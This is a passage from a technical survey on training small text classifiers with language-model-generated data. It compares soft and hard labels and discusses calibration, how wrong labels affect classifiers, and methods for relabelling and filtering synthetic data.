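The first term is the cross-entropy with the human label *y*. The second compares the student's probabilities *p* with the teacher's, *q*, both computed from scores divided by a temperature *T*. At *T* = 2, teacher probabilities of 98% and 2% become 87.5% and 12.5%, so the less likely classes have more influence. The factor *T*² makes up for the smaller gradients at high temperatures. *FunDM* (2026) notes that, for a fixed teacher, the second term has the same gradients as cross-entropy with soft labels. GPT3Mix's treatment of synthetic texts thus corresponds to α = 0 and *T* = 1.

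*Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) reports distilling a Llama model of 3 billion parameters into ModernBERT, a recent relative of BERT, with *T* = 4 and a weight of 0.7 on the soft labels. The student reached F1 scores of 0.845 and 0.851 on two datasets, compared with 0.873 and 0.858 for the teacher. The teacher processed only about 2 texts a second, compared with 90 for the student. The student also learned from human labels, so these scores do not isolate the contribution of the soft labels.

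Soft labels can also add little if the teacher was trained on the texts it labels. The 559-million-parameter teacher for *GoiBERT* (2026), a set of small Vietnamese models, fitted its training examples so closely that its probabilities for them were almost hard labels. *GoiBERT* therefore split the data into five parts, trained a teacher on four of them to label the fifth, and repeated this for each part. The same problem could affect anyone who fine-tunes a generator on a few seed examples and then uses it to produce soft labels for those seeds.

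The best evidence that probabilities specific to each text help comes from human labels. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026), a version of RoBERTa trained on the full spread of annotators' answers reached 78.4% accuracy, compared with 74.7% with hard labels. The correlation between the classifier's uncertainty and the annotators' rose from 0.35 to 0.62. Label smoothing, which spreads probability evenly regardless of the text, left the correlation between 0.35 and 0.37 at all five settings. However, disagreement among annotators is direct evidence that a text is ambiguous, while a language model's probabilities are only estimates.

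### The GPT3Mix comparison

Yoo and colleagues compared soft and hard labels on SST-2, with curie as the generator and DistilBERT as the classifier. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Real data used | No synthetic texts | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 55.8 | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| 0.3% | 64.9 | 67.7 | 80.0 |
| 1% | 77.9 | 79.0 | 84.3 |

Accuracy was 9.6, 12.3 and 5.3 points higher with soft labels than with hard labels. With hard labels, most of the benefit of synthetic text disappeared, leaving only 1.1 points at 1%. Accuracy at the smallest size varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 8.0 points for hard labels and 6.5 for soft, but the gaps at the other two sizes are too large to be due to chance.

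However, softness was not the only difference. Yoo and colleagues took the hard labels from a beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial sequences at each step and returns the most probable complete sequence, here a text with its label. These labels may have been worse than if they had taken the likelier of the two class words. It is also unclear whether the texts stayed the same. If the search chose those too, it would have favoured predictable sentences, and repetitive texts lowered the score of ZeroGen's film-review classifier by about nine points.

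The soft-label and hard-label runs may also have used different amounts of synthetic text. Yoo and colleagues describe both this test and their comparison of generator sizes as using curie with five synthetic texts for each real one. But curie's texts gave 71.2%, 80.0% and 84.3% in this test, and 65.9%, 74.6% and 83.4% in the comparison of generator sizes. The higher scores are identical to those from an experiment with ten synthetic texts for each real one. If the hard-label runs used five, they should be compared with the lower scores, which shrinks the advantage of soft labels to between 4 and 7 points.

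A clean test would use a fixed set of texts and record the generator's label probabilities for each text once. One classifier would train on those probabilities and another on the more likely class, with everything else equal. A third could train on the same probabilities shuffled among texts of the same class. If the third did as well as the first, the benefit of soft labels would come from making the labels less certain in general, as label smoothing does, and not from the generator's probabilities for individual texts.

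### Changing only the labels

Choi and colleagues came close to the first two parts of that test in 2024. They used GPT-2 XL to write texts of a given sentiment on any subject and then to estimate the sentiment of each text. They trained DistilBERT either on the estimated probabilities (soft labels) or on the more likely class (hard labels), and repeated the comparison with ZeroGen's film reviews. Soft labels did better both times, by an average of 1.2 and 0.7 points respectively over seven sentiment datasets. On SST-2, soft labels added half a point in Choi and colleagues' own method, compared with 5 to 12 points in GPT3Mix.

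Even that small gain may depend little on the individual texts. GPT-2 XL rated "No one likes it. Nobody wants it. It is a disgrace" 70% negative and a statement that a company had ceased operations 71% negative. The insult and the dry fact received nearly the same label, which is close to what label smoothing would have produced.

A newer and more tightly controlled comparison found no overall benefit from soft labels. In *Large Decision Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.8-27B write short decision tasks with lettered answers, then solve each one four times with written reasoning. The soft label was each answer's share of the four votes, and the hard label was the majority answer. They trained two models, one on each kind of label, on the same 10,331 tasks for the same number of steps.

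| Study | Model that supplied the labels | Model trained on them | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, own method | GPT-2 XL | DistilBERT | 74.45 | 75.68 |
| Choi and colleagues, ZeroGen texts | GPT-2 XL | DistilBERT | 74.17 | 74.90 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | 83.1 | 83.5 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.5-9B | 77.4 | 76.6 |

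The last two rows give accuracy on human-labelled validation tasks. Across all four of Chen and colleagues' evaluation sets, soft labels did better in three of eight comparisons and hard labels in five, mostly by less than half a point. But this was a weak test of soft labels, because they had kept only tasks on which at least three of the four votes agreed. Every soft label therefore gave its top answer either 75% or 100%. This filter also removed the ambiguous tasks, where soft labels should help most. The trained models were also far larger than BERT.

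In the same experiment, improving the quality of the labels helped more than making them soft. On one set of newly written tasks, the larger model scored 2.5 points higher with hard labels based on reasoning than with labels from Qwen3.8-27B's immediate answers, and the smaller model scored 2.3 points higher. Language models also produced the reference answers for those tasks, so part of the gain may be agreement between models.

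Human labels still work much better than a model's soft labels. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B on 10,000 legal questions, each asking for the right court holding or for no answer if none of the options fits. The soft labels came from Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for every allowed answer. Accuracy rose from 43.6% to 63.8% with Jev's probabilities and to 74.9% with the correct answers as hard labels. Training on Jev's probabilities also made Qwen3-8B behave much like Jev and decline to answer far too often (24.6%, against 7.2% after training on correct answers). The experiment changed both the source and the softness of the labels, so it cannot show what softness adds, but it does show that a full set of probabilities doesn't make up for the mistakes of the model that produced them.

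### Confidence that does not match accuracy

Soft labels are only as good as the probabilities behind them. A model is well calibrated if, among all the texts it rates 75% positive, about three-quarters really are positive. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error. It sorts *n* predictions into groups *B*ₘ of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

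$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Chen and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.22 for Gemma-4-31B before any training on their tasks, compared with 0.06 for Qwen3.8-27B. A model that was always 95% confident and right 75% of the time would have an error of 0.20. To correct Gemma, they had to divide its scores by a temperature of 10 to 12. At a temperature of 11, a two-class probability of 99.99% becomes about 70%. Without that correction, Gemma's soft labels would often be practically the same as hard labels, and distillation would gain nothing from using them instead.

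Dividing every score by the same temperature never changes which class ranks first. Miscalibration that a single temperature can correct therefore distorts soft labels but not hard ones, which is an argument for hard labels when nobody can check the probabilities. Chen and colleagues had 1,256 human-labelled examples for fitting the temperature, but a developer with ten seed examples could only estimate it roughly.

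A generator may also give some label words too much probability, such as by rating "positive" likelier than "negative" regardless of the review. Cook and Song describe a common correction, which is to measure each label's probability after a blank input and adjust for it. If a blank review gave 60% positive and 40% negative, dividing the 75% and 25% for "Groundbreaking, disturbing" by these figures and rescaling would give 67% and 33%. Replacing label words with letters such as A and B can also introduce bias, since models can give certain letters higher probability, and it lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points on average in Cook and Song's tests. The order of the options seems to be a smaller problem for models trained on this format. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the options, 89–97% of the answers stayed the same.

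### When the probabilities are hidden

Many commercial models return only text. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) lists GPT-4 and Gemini among the teachers that give a student only their predictions. Other interfaces show probabilities for only the few most likely words, and treating the missing ones as zero distorts the soft labels. Suppose the teacher's probabilities for four classes are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the interface shows only the first two. Setting the others to zero and rescaling gives 0.625, 0.375, 0 and 0. The gradient for the third class then equals the student's predicted probability, so training pushes that probability towards zero, although the teacher assigned the class 0.15.

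Wu, Manoharan and colleagues met this problem when sorting requests into 60 categories (*Student-Guided Teacher Distillation for Efficient LLM Task Routing*, 2026). To save money, their teacher scored only a shortlist of categories for each request. They argue that filling in zeros for the other categories teaches the student to be overconfident, and they now use the shortlists only for hard labels. Their successive versions differ in too many other ways to show how much harm the zeros did.

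The simplest substitute is to ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. This multiplies the cost and gives only a coarse estimate. With ten answers, the estimate of a true probability of 75% has a standard error of about 14 points. The sampling temperature also affects the counts. At the temperature of 0.5 that Cook and Song used, an answer with a probability of 75% would appear about 90% of the time. Even a few answers may help, judging by the experiment with human annotators. Three labels per text brought 86% of the full improvement in how closely the classifier matched the annotators' probabilities, but only 54% of the improvement in telling ambiguous texts from clear ones.

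Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence. *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) repeats the question and averages the replies, and *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) includes a version with ten rewordings of the prompt. Cook and Song compared stated confidence and repeated sampling with direct readings of the label probabilities, using eleven open models and five datasets. They measured the chance that a correct answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Direct readings scored 0.74–0.77, while stated confidence and repeated sampling scored 0.57–0.66.

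Asking the model to state its confidence on a five-step verbal scale gave the best calibration of all the methods. The two findings are compatible because a model that gives 80% confidence every time and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence is the same for a clear review as for a mixed one. Soft labels built from that confidence would be equivalent to label smoothing.

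On other tasks, models' stated confidence is not even well calibrated. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, asked models to score texts for qualities such as politeness and to estimate the chance that each score was close to the human score. GPT-5-mini's scores agreed best with people's, yet its calibration error was 0.47. In a study of US central bank minutes, keeping only the sentences on which GPT-5-nano was more than 90% confident moved the results further from those based on human labels.

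They then turned each score and its stated confidence into a soft label and trained BERT on these labels. Calibration error fell by 43.2% on average, so a small classifier's probabilities can be more trustworthy than the confidence figures it learned from. They aimed to improve calibration, and these figures do not show whether soft labels also made BERT more accurate than hard labels would have.

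A model that cannot give a useful probability for each label may still be able to list the plausible ones. In *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a large model lists every label it considers plausible when it is unsure, and a small model learns from these lists to predict a single label. The approach worked on six text classification tasks. For "Groundbreaking, disturbing", the list would contain both "positive" and "negative". This loses the 75%, but it avoids labelling the review as simply positive.

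## How labels go wrong and what that does to a classifier

How much wrong labels harm a classifier depends on how many there are and whether they follow a pattern. Some barely affect it, while others make it consistently wrong about a whole type of text.

### Where wrong labels come from

In zero-shot generation, labels usually go wrong because the text drifts away from the requested class. GPT-2 XL chooses each word based on the prompt and the text it has written so far, and only the prompt specifies the class. If it happens to pick "great" early in a negative review, the rest will probably be praise. This would explain why ZeroGen's labels were almost always right when GPT-2 chose the most likely word each time, and wrong more often when it sampled from the forty most likely words.

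In *Self-Guided Noise-Free Data Generation for Efficient Zero-Shot Learning*, Gao, Pi and colleagues give examples of mislabelled ZeroGen-style reviews. One review labelled negative begins by saying that the film "does a great job of capturing the fear and battle" of American troops in Afghanistan. Another, labelled positive, begins "One of the worst cult films ever made". They attribute the errors to the generator's lack of training in following instructions.

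A generator can also write text that is irrelevant to the task. It might summarise a plot when prompted for a negative review, and then neither label is correct. Gao and colleagues found a small number of such texts, but their two examples are doubtful. They count "A fresh and visceral portrait of a man", labelled negative, as irrelevant, but it reads like ordinary praise for a film and is probably another case of drift.

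Irrelevant text is a problem in real data too. Bai, Kruspe and Zhu (2025), in *Generating Synthetic Oracle Datasets to Analyze Noise Impact*, classified buildings as commercial or residential from tweets sent nearby. Many real tweets, such as "Just posted a photo @ Baxter Hall", contain no information about a building's use. On real tweets, a multilingual BERT had F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.64 for the two classes, hardly better than a simple word-counting classifier (0.61 and 0.66). On tweets that Llama-3.3-70B wrote about the same buildings, BERT scored 0.91 for both classes and the simple classifier about 0.84. Bai and colleagues conclude that irrelevant text stops BERT from learning to use context. But the synthetic tweets may simply be easier to classify, and BERT trained on them scored only 0.66 and 0.52 on real tweets.

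Borderline texts have labels that are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. One synthetic review that Gao and colleagues accept as positive calls a film "Not worth the time for the main actors" but praises its story, and careful annotators could disagree on its label. Such texts are more common when classes differ only slightly, as in SST-5's five grades of sentiment.

A paraphrase has a wrong label only if the rewording changes the meaning, for example by turning "a feast for the eyes" into "nice to look at, at least". Cegin and colleagues found no such mistakes in the large-model paraphrases they checked.

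### How many labels are wrong

Gao and colleagues estimated the share of correct labels by counting how often the labels matched the predictions of a strong reference classifier, a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large. The Amazon reviews are of electronics and the Yelp reviews are of restaurants.

| Labels that match the reference classifier | IMDb | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled reviews | 96.22% | 96.60% | 98.35% |
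| ZeroGen's synthetic reviews | 75.86% | 93.58% | 94.47% |

Some of the mismatches are the reference classifier's mistakes. If it misclassified the same share of synthetic reviews as of human-labelled ones, and its mistakes were unrelated to the generator's, then about 22% of the synthetic IMDb labels were wrong, but only 3–4% of the Amazon and Yelp labels.

The reference classifier may well have been less reliable on synthetic text, though, which could account for part of the low IMDb figure. The synthetic reviews that Gao and colleagues print are one or two sentences long, while real IMDb reviews are much longer. They don't explain why GPT-2 XL did so much worse on films than on restaurants. They also call the share of erroneous IMDb data small, which is hard to reconcile with a mismatch on almost a quarter of the reviews.

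A high match rate with a reference classifier doesn't guarantee useful data. When the reweighting method SunGen selected examples from the Amazon and Yelp reviews, the match rate fell by about four points, but the resulting classifiers improved. Among correctly labelled texts, a reference classifier is most likely to get the difficult ones wrong, and these can also be the most useful for training a new classifier.

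Newer generators can produce much cleaner labels, at least with screening. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, had Qwen3.8-27B write short messages to fit a given answer, such as the department that should handle a customer's request. The same model then classified each message without seeing the intended answer, and they kept only the messages for which the two answers matched. A model from another family disagreed with 3.5% of the labels on 1,065 test messages. That figure measures disagreement after screening had already removed many of Qwen's mistakes, and it doesn't count mistakes that both models share.

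### When wrong labels change the decision

Suppose there are two classes, and let η(*x*) be the true probability that text *x* is positive. A labeller marks a share *r*₁ of the truly positive texts as negative and a share *r*₀ of the truly negative texts as positive, whatever the texts say. A text can then have a positive label in two ways. It may be positive and keep its label, or be negative and have its label flipped. The probability of a positive label is therefore:

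$$\tilde\eta(x)=(1-r_1)\,\eta(x)+r_0\,\big(1-\eta(x)\big)=r_0+(1-r_0-r_1)\,\eta(x)$$

With unlimited data, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the classifier predicts this noisy probability. The classifier answers "positive" when the noisy probability is above 0.5. Solving for the true probability, and assuming that *r*₀ + *r*₁ is less than one, gives:

$$\eta(x)>\frac{0.5-r_0}{1-r_0-r_1}$$

If both rates are 0.2, the threshold is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, so the classifier makes the same decisions as one trained on perfect labels. If *r*₁ is 0.3 and *r*₀ is 0.05, the threshold rises to 0.45/0.65, or about 0.69. A review with a 60% chance of being positive then has a 44% chance of a positive label, so the classifier classifies it as negative. A review with a 95% chance is still classified as positive. These unequal rates therefore change decisions only for texts whose chance of being positive is between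 50% and 69%, and a task with mostly clear-cut texts has few of those. The damage is much worse once more than half of one class has the wrong label. With *r*₁ at 0.55 and *r*₀ at zero, the threshold is above one, so the classifier never classifies a text as positive.

Even with unequal error rates, the noisy probability rises whenever the true one does, so the classifier still ranks texts correctly from least to most positive. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), which deals with astronomical data, notes that the only difficulty is finding the right threshold. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that in most problems noisy labels alone do not determine the best decision rule, but a modest set of correctly labelled texts can supply the threshold.

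*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues, 2021) suggests a way to test whether the two classes have different label error rates. An expert picks texts that could equally well belong to either class, so that η(*x*) is 0.5. A classifier trained on the noisy labels should give these texts an average probability of 0.5 if the rates are equal, but 0.375 if the rates are 0.3 and 0.05. The test applies to logistic regression, and suitable texts may be hard to find.

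Unequal error rates can do less harm when the data is generated from class names. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 reviews for each class, but 300 of the "negative" ones are actually praise and 50 of the "positive" ones are criticism. The set then has 1,250 truly positive reviews, 24% of them mislabelled, and 750 truly negative ones, 6.7% of them mislabelled. The formula puts the threshold at 0.625. But 62.5% of the reviews in this set are truly positive, so a text that is equally typical of both classes also has a true probability of 0.625. The two effects cancel, and the classifier still separates the classes in the right place for users who send equal numbers of each. This works only if the developer requests equal numbers and the mistakes don't depend on what the texts say. It doesn't apply when a model labels existing texts.

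### Why evenly spread mistakes still do harm

The derivation assumes unlimited data, in which every text has many near-identical neighbours and the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones. In a small set, wrong labels can outnumber correct ones by chance. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, most of the labels in a group of five similar reviews will be wrong about 6% of the time. At 40%, this happens 32% of the time.

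To measure how wrong labels affect a classifier, Khan and Misri replaced some of the labels on their 2,818 training messages. They trained Laya, a classifier built on ModernBERT-large, which has about 395 million parameters. For comparison, they also trained a logistic regression based on counts of short sequences of words and characters. The table gives accuracy in per cent on test messages with unaltered labels.

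| Labels replaced | Laya | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| none | 86.9 | 85.9 |
| 10%, at random | 86.7 | 82.8 |
| 20%, at random | 83.5 | 79.1 |
| 40%, at random | 78.1 | 66.4 |
| 20%, with the most easily confused answer | 79.4 | 75.8 |

Random mistakes did more damage when there was less training data. In Laya's results, replacing 20% of the labels lowered the score by 3.4 points with the full training set and by 5.6 points with half of it. The full set with 20% random mistakes was as useful as an estimated 1,100 correctly labelled messages. Each result with wrong labels comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. The test messages also came from the same generator as the training messages, so the losses on real messages could differ.

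Wrong labels also made Laya less confident. With correct labels, its average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy. With 40% random mistakes, its average confidence was 24.3 points below its accuracy. The formula for the noisy probability implies that confidence should drop, since with two classes and equal error rates of 0.4, a text that is certainly positive has only a 60% chance of a positive label. However, Laya's training program also adjusts its confidence using a sample of the training data, and that sample contained wrong labels.

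The other reason evenly spread mistakes matter is that a network can memorise them. A network with millions of parameters can give similar texts different answers, so with enough passes through the data it can learn each label individually, including the wrong ones. When Gao and colleagues trained an LSTM on ZeroGen's IMDb reviews, its accuracy on the training data rose steadily, but its accuracy on real reviews soon began to fall.

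They attribute the fall to wrong labels, but a network that trains for longer could also pick up quirks of GPT-2's writing, which would produce a similar curve. The fall disappeared when they trained on SunGen's selection, which contained fewer wrong labels. This supports their explanation, but the selection also changed which texts the network saw, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two causes. More data helped even without cleaning. The LSTM's accuracy on real reviews was 62.4% with 10,000 synthetic reviews, 71.5% with 200,000 and 78.3% with a million.

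Pre-trained networks can memorise wrong labels quickly. In *Noise-Robust Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Language Models via External Guidance*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned BERT on two news datasets with 20% of the labels wrong. Early in training, BERT was already about as confident in the wrong labels as in the right ones. Once it has learned to label a particular post about cars as "hardware", its prediction can no longer be used to detect the mistake.

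A pre-trained network can memorise wrong labels on its training texts and still classify most new texts correctly, because it has already learned during pre-training which texts have similar meanings. This is consistent with the view of Gao and colleagues that pre-trained networks resist noise better. DistilBERT scored 84.3% on the IMDb task, about 13 points more than the LSTM with the same number of synthetic reviews.

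### Mistakes that depend on the text

A generator's mistakes are rarely spread evenly. Suppose a quarter of all reviews are sarcastic, and the model that labels them gets 90% of the sarcastic ones wrong but only 10% of the others. Overall, 30% of the labels are wrong. If those mistakes were spread randomly across all reviews, a classifier with unlimited data would learn to label every clear review correctly. Because they are concentrated in sarcastic reviews, it instead learns to mislabel those, and so gets a quarter of all reviews wrong. More data from the same source would only reinforce the error.

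*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) shows that wrong labels leave the best possible classifier unchanged exactly when, for every text, the most probable noisy label is also the most probable true one. When mistakes are random and spread evenly over *K* classes, this holds until the share of wrong labels reaches (*K* − 1)/*K*, which is 50% for two classes and 89% for nine. When the mistakes all go to one other class, the limit is 50% however many classes there are.

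The last row of the table above shows that mistakes with a pattern can do harm well below that limit. Khan and Misri replaced 20% of the labels with the answer that earlier versions of Laya had most often confused with the right one, so questions about logging in, for example, were labelled as questions about passwords. This lowered the classifier's score by 7.4 points, more than twice as much as random mistakes at the same rate. In theory the correct labels still outnumbered the wrong ones for every answer, but 2,818 messages were not enough for the classifier to benefit fully from that.

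Language models' real mistakes probably fall between these two kinds. The second model in their study disagreed with 33 labels on multiple-choice questions. In 16 of those cases it chose the easily confused answer, compared with about nine expected from random choices. That number fell to 11 when they identified the confusable pairs without using the disputed messages, so the evidence for a pattern is weak.

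### Language models' mistakes compared with random ones

In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied such mistakes by asking language models to label human-written texts and comparing the answers with human labels. Without examples in the prompt, Llama-3-70B mislabelled about 8% of the training texts when identifying financial forecasts (two classes), 24% for newsgroup topics (20), 30% for TREC's question types (six) and 49% for SemEval (nine), where the task is to name the relation between two nouns in a sentence. The paper's appendix instead lists 92% for financial forecasts, and the corresponding complements for the other tasks, as the "noise ratio". Those figures must be shares of correct labels, because the experiments assume error rates of 10%, 30%, 30% and 50% for the same four tasks.

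On SemEval, error rates ranged from about 39% for GPT-4o to 56% for Mixtral-8x22B. Adding an example of each relation to the prompt changed these rates by no more than two percentage points. The models are from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

To compare kinds of mistakes, Ye, Zhang and colleagues also artificially corrupted half of SemEval's human labels, and produced a further set of labels by majority vote among 164 expert-written rules. They trained BERT on each set, first without correction and then with their own correction method, SiDyP. The last two columns give accuracy in per cent on correctly labelled test sentences.

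| Source of the wrong labels | Share wrong | BERT | With SiDyP |
|---|---|---|---|
| random, spread over all other classes | 50% | 65.1 | 74.3 |
| random, with a probability that depends on the text | 50% | 59.8 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 49% | 51.6 | 64.3 |
| random, always moved to the next class | 50% | 41.0 | 59.6 |
| experts' rules | 16% | 84.1 | 85.9 |

The order of the rows fits the theory. When half the labels are wrong but spread over eight other classes, each wrong class receives only about 6%, and BERT can still recognise the right one. When all the mistakes go to the next class, right and wrong labels are equally common. Llama's mistakes fall between these cases. It labelled some relations far more accurately than others, and its wrong answers tended to be related to the right ones. Llama and GPT-4 also made similar mistakes, so a vote between them would leave many of them uncorrected.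 The experts' rules made similarly structured mistakes but far fewer, so BERT's high score in that row doesn't show that their mistakes were less harmful.

SiDyP corrects BERT's predictions with a second model. It first fine-tunes BERT on the noisy labels and records how its internal representation of each text changes during training. Texts with wrong labels tend to stay further from the other texts in their assigned class, so SiDyP sets the most distant ones aside as suspect. It then counts the labels of each text's nearest trusted neighbours. If almost all of them agree, SiDyP treats that label as correct. Otherwise it keeps a short list of candidate labels, each with a probability.

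The second model learns from these labels how to get from a noisy label *ỹ* to the true label *y*. It is a diffusion model, which begins with random numbers and refines them step by step into a label. During training, candidates that match its predictions gain weight. For a new text, SiDyP combines the two models:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{\tilde y}p(\tilde y\mid x)\,p(y\mid \tilde y,x)$$

Suppose BERT gives a review a 70% chance of a negative label and a 30% chance of a positive one. The second model estimates that for reviews like this, a negative label is wrong 40% of the time and a positive label is right 90% of the time. The corrected probability that the review is positive is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.55, so the prediction changes from negative to positive.

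With labels from prompts without examples, SiDyP raised BERT's accuracy by an average of 7.21 points across eight comparisons. Five of these used SemEval, where the labels had the most errors to correct. On the other three datasets, the gains were 4.1 points for question types, 3.1 for financial forecasts and 1.5 for newsgroup topics, where the corrected classifier still scored slightly below Llama itself (72.7% against 74.0%). SiDyP also needs an estimate of the error rate. The estimates in these experiments were close to the true rates, but a developer without human labels would have to guess.

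All these labels belonged to real texts, so the results carry over only partly to generated data. SiDyP depends on similar texts with correct labels, which may be missing if a generator always mislabels a certain kind of review. Text irrelevant to the task has no correct label to recover.

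## Correcting generated data by relabelling, filtering and reweighting

If wrong labels are the main problem with generated data, a developer can try to correct for them by relabelling each text with a model, filtering out texts that look wrong, or giving doubtful texts less weight in training. All three methods need a way to tell good examples from bad ones. Real labelled text is the obvious guide, but the developer has little of it, so the usefulness of these methods depends largely on whether they work without it.

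### Relabelling texts near the boundary

*PromptMix* (Sahu, Vechtomova and colleagues, 2023) prompts a language model to write texts that lie between two classes, then prompts the same model to relabel each text, because the intended label may be wrong. It targets these borderline texts because most generated texts are typical of their class, and typical examples teach a classifier little about where one class ends and the next begins.

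The first prompt gives GPT-3.5 human-written descriptions of four randomly chosen classes, with two seed examples of each, and asks for texts that belong, for example, 75% to one class and 25% to another. One of the datasets, Banking77, contains customers' questions to a bank, sorted into 77 classes. A request for 75% "age limit" (how old someone must be to open an account) and 25% "ATM support" produced "Can I open an account for my teenage daughter?", which fits. It also produced "Do I need to be over a certain age to use an ATM?", which is really about ATMs.

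In the second step, GPT-3.5 classifies every text again, and its label replaces the old one. Long prompts made it less accurate, so a program first picks the five most likely classes by comparing the text's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, with those of the seed examples. BERT then trains on the seeds and the relabelled texts.

The table shows BERT's accuracy in per cent. "Ordinary" texts come from the same prompt without the instruction to mix classes. The last column is GPT-3.5's own accuracy on the real test texts.

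| Dataset | Ordinary | Ordinary, relabelled | Mixed | Mixed, relabelled | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77, 77 classes | 74.4 | 78.5 | 74.2 | 80.1 | 79.9 |
| TREC, six question types | 70.1 | 71.6 | 63.3 | 73.7 | 74.4 |
| SUBJ, subjective or objective | 87.0 | 90.0 | 77.3 | 91.7 | 90.4 |
| Twitter Complaints, complaint or not | 71.0 | 72.3 | 66.8 | 78.4 | 88.6 |

Mixing the texts lowered accuracy on every dataset, by almost 10 points on SUBJ. Relabelling the mixed texts then raised it by 6 to 14 points, so much of that gain recovered accuracy lost in mixing. The full method scored higher than training on ordinary texts that GPT-3.5 had also relabelled, by about 2 points on three datasets and 6 on the fourth.

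The number of changed labels follows the same pattern. GPT-3.5 changed 42% of the labels on SUBJ's mixed texts, so the original labels were little better than chance, but only 6% on the ordinary texts. Relabelling helps little when the first labels are mostly right. Sahu and colleagues also relabelled texts from an earlier method that shows the generator one class at a time, with its description. BERT's accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.2% on SUBJ and fell from 66.1% to 65.2% on Twitter Complaints.

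These experiments also used more real data than two examples per class, because the researchers tuned the training settings on the full validation sets of Banking77 and TREC, which together contain about 1,500 labelled questions.

### A generator that checks its own work

Checking generated labels against a second source is most useful when the two sources make different mistakes. Suppose there are two possible labels, a generator mislabels 20% of its texts, a checker mislabels 10%, and a filter keeps only the texts on which they agree. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 72% of the texts and both are wrong on 2%, so under 3% of the remaining labels are wrong. If all the checker's mistakes fall on texts that the generator also mislabelled, both are right on 80% and both are wrong on 10%, so 11% of the remaining labels are wrong.

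A model that checks its own texts is probably closer to the second case. If it interprets a class wrongly, it will generate texts that fit that interpretation and then classify them as correct. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that they rely completely on GPT-3.5's labels.

A language model that is weak at generating labelled texts is also weak at checking them. When Choi and colleagues had GPT-2 XL relabel its own texts with hard labels, DistilBERT's average accuracy on seven sentiment datasets rose only from 73.22% to 74.45%. PromptMix gained much more from using a stronger model. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 for both generating and relabelling raised BERT's accuracy on TREC from 73.7% to 86.2%, close to the 88.2% that GPT-4 achieved when it classified the test questions itself.

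Relabelling cannot repair the text itself. One of the "tweets" in PromptMix begins "This tweet also expresses an opinion about a product". GPT-3.5 changed its label from "no complaint" to "complaint", but the text is still a description of a tweet, not a realistic tweet. Sometimes GPT-3.5 replied that a sentence belonged to none of the classes. The program then assigned the class whose name was closest to that reply, so the sentence entered the training set with a more or less arbitrary label. Dropping those sentences would have been safer.

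Results on Twitter Complaints suggest that the generated texts can matter more than their labels. GPT-3.5 classified 88.6% of the real tweets correctly, so it could evidently recognise complaints, but BERT trained on the generated data reached only 78.4%. Sahu and colleagues think two examples per class were too few to convey how varied real complaints are.

### Other models as judges

Recent projects often use one or more separate models to check the generated data. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), several language models vote on each synthetic example generated for a classifier of safe and unsafe messages. A program drops an example if the models confidently contradict its label. It also drops every example labelled unsafe that the models do not classify as unsafe. The second rule removes harmless texts with the wrong label,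 but presumably also removes well-disguised harmful texts, which a safety classifier particularly needs in its training data.

Model judges also miss many bad examples. *DKL* (2026) used Llama 3.1 70B to rate generated question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 10 and kept only those rated 10. This removed only about 71% of the pairs that people had identified as ill-formed, while cutting one book's set of questions from 425 to 313 and another's from 2,269 to 1,554. These pairs were not classification data, and a single label may be easier to check than a whole answer.

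*Adjudicator* (You and Paul, 2025) tested language models as judges of existing labels, using 1,000 items from a benchmark of noisy labels. A single model had an F1 score of 0.48, and a group of models that debated and voted scored 0.59. When the group also had a knowledge graph, a network of facts about the items, it scored 0.99. The sample is described as "balanced", which suggests that half the labels were wrong. If so, flagging every label as wrong would score 0.67 at finding the errors, more than either version without the graph. Adding the graph improved the score much more than adding models did, but the jump to 0.99 also raises the suspicion that the graph came close to containing the answers.

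The figures from *DKL* and *Adjudicator* measure how well judges find errors, but a better filter need not produce a better classifier. In *Generate then Refine*, Lin, Hasibi and Verberne (2024) tested an older kind of filter. They had Llama-3 8B write requests for CLINC150, a dataset of 150 intents, and trained DistilBERT on them. It reached 73.8% accuracy on intents with no real examples. When they generated many more requests and kept those with the highest SuperGen score, which favours texts the generator rates as most probable, accuracy fell to 71.4%. The selected texts were also less varied. The same happened with a second generator and on a second dataset.

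### Learning a weight for every text

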